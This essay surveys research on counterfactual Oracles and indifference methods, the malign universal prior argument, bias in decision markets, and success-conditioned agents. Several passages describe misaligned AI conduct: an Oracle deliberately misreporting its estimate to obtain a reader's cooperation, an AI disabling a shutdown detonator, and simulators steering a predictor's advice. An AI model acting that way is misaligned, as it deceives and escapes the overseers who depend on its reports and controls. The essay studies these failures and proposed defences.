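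Armstrong also says that a well-designed false belief, such as an Oracle's supposition that nobody will read its answer, should change the Oracle's expectations about the future but not its beliefs about the past. He therefore sends messages through noisy wires or quantum events, which are meant to cut the connection between the two. He warns that the scheme fails if the Oracle infers something unusual about the past from nobody reading its answer. Supposing that Y = y* fails in this way, because it is meant to change only what people go on to read but also changes the AI's beliefs about where the message came from.

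### False thermodynamic miracles

In another proposal, Armstrong wants an AI to act as if an extremely improbable event had occurred. A signal travels down a wire surrounded by noisy gas. Very rarely, the random motion of the molecules erases the signal and writes another in its place, which he calls a thermodynamic miracle. The designers give the AI the same utility in every world where this doesn't happen. If X is the miracle, C the constant and A whatever else matters, the AI maximises

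P(not X) × C + P(X) × u(X, A).

If the AI can't influence X, only u(X, A) depends on its actions. It therefore acts as if X were certain, although it knows that X almost certainly won't happen.

Suppose the signal is a 100-bit code that switches on a second AI. After a miracle, the signal would be 100 random bits, which match the code with probability 2^−100. The first AI therefore plans as if the second will stay off. In fact, the code gets through unchanged. The first AI now cares only about worlds in which the molecules happened to replace the code with an exact copy of itself, so it acts as if that had happened. Armstrong calls this a false thermodynamic miracle.

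The idea develops Armstrong's earlier work on indifference. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. The AI would normally try to disable the explosives or take control of the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it has no reason to do either.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) prove the general result in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* and call it "effective disbelief". An agent that gets a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads will bet against heads at any odds, as if it were certain of tails, because nothing it does can change its reward if the coin lands heads. The proof requires that the agent can't affect the probability of the event it is meant to disregard.

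In one example, a robot at a concert is meant to give wristbands to adults, and it later earns a reward for each drink it sells to someone wearing one. People check only 1 per cent of customers, so the robot gives everybody a wristband to sell more drinks. If its reward counts only when a person checks, the robot acts as if somebody will always check, and it gives wristbands only to customers it believes are adults.

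Changing a reward and changing a prior have different long-run effects. In the discussion of the Kennedy post, Armstrong compares an AI with a prior of 2/3 for heads with one that receives double rewards when a coin lands heads. Evidence that the coin is fair will gradually move the first AI's probability to 1/2. The second AI can know that the coin is fair and still act as if heads had a probability of 2/3.

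Readers of the wire proposal raised two problems:

- An AI that cares only about worlds with a miracle will accept any cost in the others. It would happily use a device that slightly improved its ability to detect thermodynamic miracles, even if the device destroyed the Earth whenever there was none.
- Once the AI sees that the code got through, strange hypotheses may take over, such as a demon that wants it to think a miracle happened. Armstrong agreed that this was a concern but thought it solvable.

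The second problem is another sender hypothesis. Suppose the AI thinks that, if something replaced the signal, there is a 10^−20 chance it was a demon that would copy the code. After the code gets through, the demon is about 13 billion times (10^−20 × 2^100) as probable as random molecules. One reader suggested using a single bit instead of 100 and having the AI plan for the case where noise flips it. Armstrong thought this seemed to work. It is the same remedy as replacing a company's name with a 5-bit code.

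Designers could try to use effective disbelief against senders too. Let Z be the event that a sender fixed Y, and pay the AI only when Z is false:

I(E) × I(Y = y) × I(not Z) × f(q, u).

The best answer is now the expectation of u given that Y = y and that no sender fixed Y, which is 0.5 for y* and 0.7 for y1. All strings are equally likely when Z is false, so an AI that can choose y will name the most useful message without needing a large power r. This doesn't change the AI's beliefs, and a separate reward for P(Y = y) can still show how likely it thinks senders are.

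But the scheme needs a way to establish whether Z is true. If the scoring process can use only the message, it assigns y* the same factor whether or not the sender exists. That factor shrinks the reward without changing which q is best, so the AI still reports almost 1. The scheme therefore needs evidence that distinguishes a sender's y* from an accidental one, and anyone with such evidence could have included it in the description of the generator.

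*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests a way to avoid that judgement. Its design puts the erasure only in the AI's planning model, and designers could similarly write a planning model in which Y is random by definition. This amounts to the intervention used in causal decision theory. The designers must be able to find Y and everything that affects it in the model the AI has learned.

| Remedy | Senders with favourite strings | Ordinary faults and intruders | Readers of Y |
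|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | No | Only if they favour no string | Only if they favour no string |
| Short list of messages | Yes | Yes, up to about 20 bits | No |
| Blocks of messages | Yes, if many strings have the same effect | Yes, on the same condition | Only readers who respond to single strings |
| Scrambling | Only those who act before the scrambler and don't know the key | Same as for senders | No |
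| Describing the generator | Reduces ε, but not enough at 126 bits | Yes, for those it rules out | No |
| Highest-to-lowest ratio | Detects them | Detects them, including harmless ones | No |
| Prior of zero | Only those the designers exclude | Only those the designers exclude | Only those the designers exclude |
| Reward that ignores their worlds | Only if the scoring process can identify them | Same as for senders | Same as for senders |

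## Hypotheses on which something else reads the AI's answer

A sender influences Y and u but does not respond to the AI's output M, so the AI's estimates stay correct. Armstrong found a second class of miracle more worrying, in which something changes u in response to M or to the erasure event E. The erasure scheme relies on nobody being able to read M in the cases that earn the AI a reward. If something reads M anyway, the answer has consequences in those cases, and the AI has a reason to choose it for its consequences.

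Armstrong and O'Rourke write the assumption as E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o, where o is the Oracle's output and F is the quantity it predicts. A reader of M makes this equation false, even if the reader isn't supernatural. The automatic process that scores erased answers has to store them, so an employee might copy one, or a much later AI system might recover it from the storage device.

### How a reader makes the AI misreport

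Suppose the AI is certain that an agent reads its answer after every erasure. The agent sets u to 1 if the AI reports 0.9 as the expectation given y*, and to 0 if it reports anything else. Under f(q, u) = −q² + 2qu, reporting 0.9 scores −0.81 + 1.8 = 0.99. Reporting 1 scores −1, because the agent then sets u to 0. Reporting 0 would be accurate but scores 0. The AI therefore reports 0.9 while expecting u to be 1. If the agent wanted a report of 0.1 instead, the AI would score 0.19 by giving it and would again expect u to be 1.

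The proof that honesty is the AI's best policy assumes that Q, the expectation of u, is fixed. Here Q changes with the AI's answer, so the proof does not apply.

The agent gains its influence in the runs without an erasure. Erasures are rare, so people usually read the figure of 0.9, see that it is higher than the 0.7 for y1, and broadcast y*. The agent has to keep its side of the bargain only when an erasure occurs and Y is y*. It doesn't have to exist, because the AI's answer depends only on how probable the AI thinks the agent is.

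Making the AI follow CDT would not help. If there is a reader, the answer causes the change in u, so CDT counts that change when the AI chooses M.

An improbable reader has little effect on the AI's answer, but more than an equally improbable sender. Let w be the probability of a reader, given that E occurs and Y = y. Moving the answer a distance d from the one that would be best if the AI expected nothing from the reader lowers expected reward by d². The reader can add at most 2w to expected reward, so d can't exceed √(2w). With w = 10^−20, the limit is 1.4 × 10^−10, whereas a sender with that probability can shift the estimate by at most 10^−20. If there is one chance in a thousand that someone steals the stored answer and acts on it, the limit is 0.045.

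An agent that cares about E but can't read M could still make the AI's answer useless to people in the runs without an erasure. If it set u to 0 after every erasure, the AI would truthfully report a figure near 0. If the agent can also trigger erasures, an erasure raises the probability that it exists by a factor of up to 1/P(E). If one run in a hundred ends in erasure, a prior of 10^−20 rises to at most 10^−18. If the designers made erasures as rare as one in a billion, an intruder with a prior of 10^−9 who would certainly trigger one would be about as likely a cause as chance.

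### When the sender also reads the answer

When y is a long, meaningful string, nearly all the probability that the AI can earn its reward for E(u | Y = y) comes from cases where an unknown agent fixed the generator's output. An agent that can do this to a guarded generator can quite possibly read a guarded answer too, so the AI chooses M mainly for worlds where something may be reading M.

Suppose the sender that favours y* also reads M. This sender has the usual prior of 10^−20 and sends y* with probability one in a million. It sets u to 1 if the AI reports 0.9 for y*, and to 0 otherwise. If chance produced y*, u still averages 0.5.

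| Length of message | Probability of the agent, given y* | Figure the AI reports | What the AI expects u to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 bits (10 characters) | 0.000012 | 0.499994 | 0.499994 |
| 77 bits (11 characters) | 0.0015 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| 84 bits (12 characters) | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| 91 bits (13 characters) | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 126 bits (18 characters) | almost 1 | 0.9 | almost 1 |

The AI starts to obey once the agent's probability passes about 12 per cent. At 84 bits, it reports 0.9 for a message after which it expects only 0.58. If the sender ignored M and always made u equal to 1, the AI would correctly report 0.58.

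This can happen even if some senders don't read the AI's answer. Suppose at 126 bits there is a 99 per cent chance that the sender makes u equal to 1 whatever M reports, and a 1 per cent chance that it enforces the demand for 0.9. If the AI refuses the demand, it reports 0.99 and earns 0.99² = 0.9801 on average. If it obeys, it earns 0.99, so it obeys.

Such a bargain would not influence the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose. They define a predictor as honest if its prior, its data and the type of model determine its answers, regardless of what those answers cause. An honest predictor therefore doesn't compare possible answers by how a reader would respond. But such a predictor can still be wrong if its prior is bad. Their safety argument measures harm by the same ideal probabilities that the predictor is trained to approximate, so it would not correct those probabilities if they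 gave too much weight to hidden agents.

### The argument that the universal prior is malign

The 10^−20 in the worked example is an assumption. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior, a famous way of assigning priors, would give hidden agents a great deal of weight. This prior, also known as the universal prior, favours simple hypotheses. Each computer program that prints a given string adds to the string's probability, and the program's contribution halves with every extra bit of length, regardless of its running time. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that the result depends on the choice of programming language (strictly, of universal Turing machine) and that no computer can calculate it exactly.

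Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in detail. Its main premises are these:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes might be enough, including a rule for reading bits out of the simulated universe.
2. Some of these beings work out that their universe is simple, and that their behaviour therefore affects the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior.
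3. Some of them want influence over other universes. They find out where people use the prior to make important decisions, and arrange the parts of their own universe that a short program would read out so that the output matches what those people observe.
4. Once their program has gained weight by predicting well, they change its output at the moment of an important decision.

The obvious rival is a program that simulates our universe and picks out the sensor whose readings people want to predict. Describing that sensor takes many bits. Xu estimates that identifying an important decision made with the prior takes a million bytes or more, so a few hundred bytes to specify a second universe would add little. The beings can also concentrate on important decisions, while the rival has to specify where in the universe to look.

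These beings produce the data that the predictor sees, as Armstrong's senders do. They are also readers if they vary later data according to its answer. David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) describes such a case. Humans ask an Oracle whether, in ten years, their president will approve of having gone to war with some aliens or of having conceded territory to them. By ordinary reasoning, war would go well. But the Oracle suspects that it is in one of millions of simulations that take little compute, whose makers share the aliens' values. These simulators will show it a satisfied president if it favours concession and a disappointed one if it favours war. It therefore predicts approval for concession, and the humans outside the simulations give up the territory.

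The story doesn't require the universal prior. Matolcsi thinks the prior matters only because one needs some way to weight the real and simulated copies in an infinite universe. The story also doesn't require an improbable message, because the simulators' probability comes from the number of copies they run. Erasing an answer would not hide it from the simulators, since they run the computer the Oracle is on.

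### Objections to the argument

One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then turns malign must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. Xu replies that nobody has to write the change into the program, because it follows from the plans of beings who evolve inside the simulation. Another objection is that the influence of beings with opposite aims should cancel out. Xu answers that weight falls so steeply with program length that one simple universe might dominate a particular decision. Even 100 equally influential universes could share the opportunity, if each tried to exert influence with 1 per cent probability.

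*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* objects that the beings could not learn from observation which features of their universe the program outputs, so they could only guess. In the comments, Christiano replies that they need only do better than a random camera on Earth, which is also very hard for a program to pick out. They could try many channels at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter into patterns or by controlling the highest-energy events.

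The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024). Beings inside a program could influence the universal prior, but they couldn't predict its use by simulating someone who uses it, because no program can compute it. They could simulate someone using a practical substitute, but they couldn't influence the substitute, because a practical method would favour fast programs and a program that simulates an entire universe is extremely slow. One commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a complete simulation, just as an expert can learn to sway a government committee without building a copy of the government.

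Cole Wyeth was sceptical of Christiano's argument until conference discussions partly persuaded him. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he explains that a predictor using the universal prior isn't given the assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. It might therefore assign a low probability to its data coming from a robot's sensors rather than from a dust cloud, and treat the fact that they do as evidence for a universe whose inhabitants care about such robots. People would not draw that conclusion, because they already know that predictors are physical objects.

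Wyeth still thinks the argument requires a lot of the hidden universe. It must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have huge computing resources, and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. The predictor must also be able to reason about them. Each important moment that passes without interference counts against the hypothesis, although the predictor may learn this slowly. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. Matolcsi also doubts that the problem will matter in the real world, at least in the medium term.

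Commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about whether a better decision theory would solve the problem. One suggested that an agent could refuse to reward anyone for simulating it, which would remove the motive to do so. Another replied that an agent needs beliefs before it can choose anything, and that corrupted beliefs would mislead it under any decision theory. Matolcsi proposes weighting each possibility by both its probability and how much the decision matters there. If there are a million simulated Oracles for every real one, but the real decision matters a billion times as much, the real case should count a thousand times as much as all the simulations together.

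### What lengthening Y can detect

The only defence Armstrong could think of against readers of M is to lengthen Y gradually and watch for a gap between the probabilities of the most and least likely strings. This can work if the reader is also the sender. With the agent in the table above, a small gap appears at 77 bits, while the AI is still answering honestly, so designers who stopped at the first sign of a gap would stop in time.

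But the AI reports the two probabilities, and a reader can interfere with those answers too. Suppose the AI also reports E(u) in the same message, and assigns a prior of 10^−20 to a reader who, after an erasure, will set u to 1 if the AI reports the two probabilities as equal and to 0 otherwise. The sender raises the probability of y* by 10^−26, so reporting the two as equal lowers the AI's reward for that probability by about 10^−52. The reader's cooperation raises the reward for E(u) by about 10^−20, so the AI will report a ratio of 1. Designers could prevent this by asking for the probabilities in a separate run whose reward doesn't depend on u, because a reader who can change only u couldn't affect that reward.

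Even an honest ratio cannot reveal a reader who has no influence over Y. The thief with one chance in a thousand of obtaining the stored answer leaves all strings of any given length equally likely, but can still shift the AI's estimate by up to 0.045. Matolcsi's simulators could also leave Y entirely random and change only what happens after the Oracle has answered.

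## Evidence from decision markets and from agents trained on successful outcomes

Nobody has built an AI that answers Armstrong's question about a 126-bit message, but two existing practices rely on conditional estimates that can be correct and still lead to bad choices. In decision markets, people bet on how well things will go if a company or government adopts a policy. Engineers also train AI systems to act as earlier agents did when things went well. The explanations that mislead people in these cases are ordinary, such as a strong economy or a lucky draw.

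### What a conditional market prices

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. A conditional market cancels every trade unless a second event occurs. Dynomight's June 2025 blog post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of Tesla's board, which could run one market on the share price that counts only if it fires Elon Musk and another that counts only if it keeps him, then choose the option whose market had the higher price. The economist Robin Hanson recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he published the general idea in 1999 and soon named its application to governance "futarchy".

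Such a price estimates the same kind of quantity as E(u | Y = y). Armstrong's AI earns nothing unless Y = y, and traders get their money back if the policy doesn't go ahead. A trader therefore only has to forecast outcomes in cases where the policy goes ahead, and those cases may have other things in common besides the policy.

In an example from *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, someone proposes a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Suppose that good and bad times are equally likely, that u is 0.8 in good times and 0.4 in bad times, and that the bull wastes money, lowering u by 0.05 in either case. Suppose also that the proposal passes with probability 0.8 in good times and 0.2 in bad times.

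| | Probability of good times | Expected u |
|---|---|---|
| Given that the bull is approved | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.67 |
| Given that the bull is rejected | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48 |
| If a coin flip imposes the bull | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| If a coin flip forbids the bull | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Approval is good news about the economy, so the market favours the bull by 0.19 even though the bull does harm. The traders are not making a mistake, because anyone who priced contracts at 0.55, based on what the bull would cause, would be selling something worth 0.67. The market can also disfavour a useful stimulus package, because its approval suggests that a crisis is coming.

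*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the general point in 2015. In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld used Newcomb's problem to argue that futarchy implements EDT. Contracts on the agent's winnings should trade far higher conditional on taking one box than on taking both, so an agent who follows the prices takes one box. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld 2018) shows that an agent that learns to do what has gone well before also ends up with EDT.

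EDT doesn't make the market's mistake, though, if the government knows whether times are good. Approving the bull then tells the government nothing new about the economy, so EDT recommends rejecting it, as CDT does. The market goes wrong because its traders know less than the decision-maker. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a reply to Dynomight, pointed out that evidential and causal markets therefore disagree even in everyday problems, where EDT and CDT agree.

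### The dispute over whether the flaw is fatal

Dynomight argues that the bias remains even when the market makes the decision, which might be expected to remove a bias caused by hidden knowledge. Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20 per cent or a 60 per cent chance of heads, and a contract pays $1 if it lands heads. The contract is worth 40 cents. If a laser scan will measure the coin first, and the bet goes ahead only if heads is more likely than tails, the contract is worth 60 cents, because the buyer gets a refund if the coin has a 20 per cent chance of heads. Cancelling bets when the market price is low has a similar effect, though the price is a less reliable measure of the coin than the scan.

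The same effect can put two options in the wrong order. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails. The market flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels bets on the other. If traders expect to learn before the market closes whether B always lands heads or always lands tails, they should pay almost $1 for a contract that pays $1 if B lands heads, since they will either win or get a refund.

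Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this market, and traders bid coin B up to 90 per cent, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The article objects that the set-up is artificial because real policies don't come with exact probabilities and a scheduled revelation. The experiment is good evidence that traders price the conditional quantity when the incentive is obvious, but it can't show how often real policies would create such an incentive.

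In that experiment, the organisers revealed coin B a day before the close, so the final prices were accurate. Dynomight then described a version in which they would not be. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once, and the same chance that the organisers reveal coin B. In 1,000 runs of this game, one would expect the following:

- 500 runs close before the organisers reveal anything. The market flips coin B, which lands heads 295 times.
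- In 295 runs, the organisers reveal that coin B always lands heads, and the market later flips it.
- In 205 runs, they reveal that it always lands tails, and the market cancels the bets on it.

Coin B lands heads in 590 of the 795 runs in which the market flips it, so a contract on it is worth about 74 cents, compared with 60 cents for coin A. In the 500 runs that close early, the market chooses the worse coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but a trick coin with a 45 per cent chance of always landing heads would still trade at 62 cents and be chosen over coin A.

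The 45 per cent coin is chosen because its price is inflated. This is a counterexample to an argument by one of Dynomight's readers, who said that the distortion affects only options that are unlikely to win, so the best option would still have the highest price.

Changing the payouts doesn't help either. Two traders may agree about what happens when a bet goes ahead but disagree about what would have happened in the cases where the market cancelled it. If the market always refunds cancelled bets, both traders expect the same return as each other under any payout rule, so no rule can make each of them bid their true belief. Dynomight proves this, and Armstrong's scheme has the same limitation.

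Hanson accepts that both coin markets give badly biased prices, but he calls the flaw minor. In each case, traders set a price, then information arrives, and then someone decides. He says he has discussed this "decision selection bias" since 1999 and that organisers can usually avoid it. They can announce the decision time just before deciding and let people with inside knowledge trade. If they don't know when they will want to decide, they can hold a new market at each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he adds that the bias rarely reverses the market's advice. He bases this on a range of hypothetical cases where the decision-maker knows exactly how each option would turn out.

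*Futarchy is parasitic* replies that putting the market in charge doesn't remove the bias, because traders can create the correlation themselves. If they all believe that a market approves bronze bulls only in good times, those with good news about the economy will buy contracts conditional on approval, which makes approval more likely in good times. Their belief then comes true, and nobody can profit by betting against it. This can happen only if the final price reveals something individual traders didn't know when they traded, so the problem should be worst when information is scattered, which is also when a market would be most useful.

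There is little field evidence for either side. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether new car features would attract customers if market researchers tested them. Traders overestimated features with low and middling prices. *Futarchy is parasitic* suggests that selection bias may be the cause, since a decision to test an odd feature would suggest that it had some merit. The post also reports that the economists who studied these markets later learned that Ford had not shown some features to customers and may have cancelled those bets, so other explanations are possible. In a second Manifold game, conditional prices determined the moves in a rock-paper-scissors match against one user. The market won 4–3, but luck alone would often produce that margin.

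### Adopting policies at random

A coin flip can substitute for an intervention, but its effect depends heavily on which bets it settles. In the simplest scheme, the market decides most proposals and a coin decides the rest. If the coin decided 5 per cent of proposals, the bull's probability of approval would fall from 0.8 to 0.785 in good times and rise from 0.2 to 0.215 in bad times. The market would still favour the bull, by 0.178 instead of 0.19. The coin would have to decide about 79 per cent of proposals before the market stopped favouring the bull.

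Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5 per cent of the proposals that the market has approved, which does less harm than adopting bad ones. A commenter asked whether the market wouldn't also have to be conditional on the rejection being random. Judging by the averages, it would. Among all rejections, including the random ones, u averages about 0.49, still far below the 0.67 for approval. Among the random rejections alone, times are good in 80 per cent of cases, as they are for approved bulls, and u averages 0.72, which shows that the bull actually lowers u by 0.05.

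*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes a scheme that Dynomight had also recommended. In 99.9 per cent of cases, the organisers cancel all bets and use the prices however they like. In the remaining 0.1 per cent, they choose at random and the bets count. Traders therefore have to forecast what happens after a random choice, so the prices for the bull should be 0.55 and 0.60.

Traders have little reason to study a question if their bets count only one time in a thousand. To give them the same incentive as an ordinary subsidy of $10,000, the organisers would have to offer $10 million and get it back whenever they cancelled the bets. The post's author thinks an insurer could cover this for a little over $10,000. One reader suggested running 1,000 markets with the same money and letting only one count.

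Decision markets may also be open to manipulation. *Futarchy is parasitic* describes a company that bids up the market on its own government contract. Suppose bets count in 1 per cent of cases, and in those cases a coin flip decides whether the company gets the contract. In the rest, officials follow the highest price 80 per cent of the time. The company then wins the contract through its high price in 79.2 per cent of cases and risks its stake in only 0.5 per cent, so it could afford to stake about 158 times what the contract is worth to it. Defenders of futarchy answer that larger subsidies would attract traders with equally large stakes on the other side.

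*Futarchy is parasitic* also claims that the bias returns as soon as officials act on the prices. That doesn't follow for an honest trader, because the bet pays only when a coin flip makes the decision, regardless of what officials do in the other cases.

In Newcomb's problem, the random scheme gives CDT's answer only if the predictor can't foresee the coin flips. If the predictor can foresee them, the prices favour one-boxing, as Price's randomisation test does.

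### Agents that imitate their own best results

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards, and the total reward in one episode is called its return. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, treats reinforcement learning as a prediction problem. Its developers trained a model on records of past episodes to predict the next action from the situation and the eventual return. To use the model, one specifies a high return and carries out the action it predicts.

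Suppose the records contain 500 episodes of a safe action that always returns 0.7, and 500 of a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. If a user asks for a return of 1, all 100 matching episodes are gambles, so the model always gambles and averages 0.2. If the user asks for at least 0.7, 100 of the 600 matching episodes are gambles, so the model gambles one time in six and averages about 0.62. More data would not help, because the model already gives the correct probability of each action given the requested return.

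EDT would choose the safe action, since the expected return is 0.7 given that action and 0.2 given the gamble. The model makes a different mistake by using the probability of an action given success, and every gamble in the successful episodes paid off.

An older approach, control as inference, shows where this optimism enters the calculation. Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial is a standard account, and Russo (2026) summarises it in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. The method adds an imaginary event, "the agent acted optimally", and conditions on it. The probability of each course of events is then proportional to its original probability times e raised to the total reward.

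Suppose the safe action earns 7 points, while a gamble has a 0.2 chance of earning 10 and otherwise earns 0. Both actions are equally likely beforehand. The safe action gets a weight of e^7, or about 1,097, and the gamble gets 0.2 × e^10 + 0.8, or about 4,406, so the agent gambles 80 per cent of the time. The agent has conditioned on its own good luck, which raises the probability that a gamble wins from 0.2 to 0.9998, and it plans as if it could count on that luck.

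The repair holds the environment's probabilities fixed and lets only the choice of action vary. Each action's weight then depends on its average reward. The weights are e^7 for the safe action and e^2 for the gamble, so the agent chooses the safe action 99 per cent of the time. CDT treats senders in the same way.

### Experiments with luck

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the Decision Transformer on three tasks that involve chance. The first was a gambling task with three actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the two are equally common in the records, a third of the episodes with a reward of 1 came from the bad gamble, so a model conditioned on a reward of 1 averages about −0.17. The second task was Connect Four against an opponent with a 20 per cent chance of not playing in the rightmost column.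 The third was a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. The records covered 100,000 steps for the first task, a million for the second and five million for the third.

Paster and colleagues also built an alternative called ESPER. It sorts episodes into groups so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict the environment's chance events, then replaces each episode's return with the average for its group. In the gamble with returns of 0.7 and 0.2, the groups could be the two actions, and a request for 0.7 would always produce the safe action.

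The best possible average score is 1 on every task. Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the value of each action directly, served as another comparison.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is doubtful, because the paper's text gives its average as at most 0.2, or a win rate of 60 per cent. Whichever figure is right, the Decision Transformer scored below ESPER. In 2048, training it on all five million steps instead of 5 per cent of them didn't improve its results. Each score comes from only three training runs, but the results agree with the paper's theorem that an agent trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if learning that an episode reached the goal would not change the probabilities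 of the environment's chance events.

The problem had not shown up in earlier benchmarks because they involved little or no randomness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still warns that, in an uncertain environment, asking for a high return selects actions with a good best case instead of a good average.

Russo's paper explains when imitating success is safe. Let V be an agent's current success rate, and let Q(a) be the success rate after action a. An agent that copies the actions in its successful episodes chooses a with its old probability multiplied by Q(a)/V. When there is a single choice to make, the new success rate is

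V + Var(Q) / V,

where Var(Q) is the variance of Q(a) across the agent's original choices. A variance can't be negative, so the success rate never falls, and Russo proves that this also holds for longer sequences of choices. The gain can be tiny. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, the rate rises only from 50 to 50.005 per cent.

The gamble above is consistent with this. If success means a return of 1, the success rate rose from 0.1 to 0.2, as the formula predicts. The average return fell from 0.45 to 0.2 because the user had chosen a poor definition of success. Russo's remedy is to count an episode with return 0.7 as a success with probability 0.7. The agent then plays safe 78 per cent of the time, and its average return rises to about 0.59.

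In a simulation with 100 actions, Russo found that a moderately high threshold for success can outperform this remedy. One action had an average return of 0.9 and little variation, while the others averaged 0.5 and varied widely. A moderately high threshold favoured the good action, but an extreme one favoured the most erratic actions and made the agent perform worse than before.

Luck matters less when developers train a language model on its own successful answers. Adding a word to a text always has the same result, so the model can repeat exactly what it did. In other settings, Russo writes, imitation "cannot re-create the luck".

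These agents condition on success and infer an action, whereas Armstrong's AI conditions on a message and estimates success, so miraculous hypotheses affect them differently. Suppose u is always 0 or 1, and an agent picks a 126-bit message by imitating the cases where u was 1. Because chance accounts for nearly all of those cases, the agent would choose y* with a probability of only about 2 × 10^−26 and would almost always broadcast noise. The friendly sender dominates the estimate of u only when that estimate is conditioned on y*.

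### Models that take their own actions as evidence

A model that imitates an expert can also make false inferences from its own actions. In 2021, Pedro Ortega and colleagues described how these "delusions" can arise in sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence, if the models do not treat their own actions as interventions.

Suppose a model learns from the records of a doctor who treats two equally common infections, A and B. The doctor sees a test result that the records omit, and gives the right drug 95 per cent of the time. The right drug brings improvement overnight with probability 0.9, and the wrong one with probability 0.1. The model then treats a patient without seeing a test result. Both drugs are equally likely to be right, so the model chooses at random and gives drug A.

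In the records, 95 per cent of patients who got drug A had infection A. If the model treats its own choice of drug A as the same kind of evidence, it puts the odds of infection A at 19 to 1. If the patient hasn't improved by morning, these odds fall by a factor of nine to about 2.1 to 1, and the model still favours drug A. But the model chose at random, so its choice was no evidence about the infection. The odds should have started even and fallen to 1 to 9, so the model should switch to drug B.

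The fix is to treat the choice as an intervention, written do(drug A), so that the model updates on how the patient responds but not on having chosen the drug. People who broadcast y* themselves and then began to suspect a friendly sender would be making the same mistake as a model that updates on its own choice.

The repair is unnecessary when no hidden factor, such as the doctor's test result, influences both the action and the outcome. *WhatIf* (2026) proves this for robots that predict the results of their movements, provided that the model accounts for the recorded history and each action sometimes occurs in the records. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) notes that when the condition holds, an ordinary model can learn the right forecasts from enough records without causal methods. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) builds the repair into its mathematics by assuming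 that an agent's own actions never change its beliefs about the environment. These results do not test whether the repair corrects a model that has already learned from an expert with hidden knowledge.
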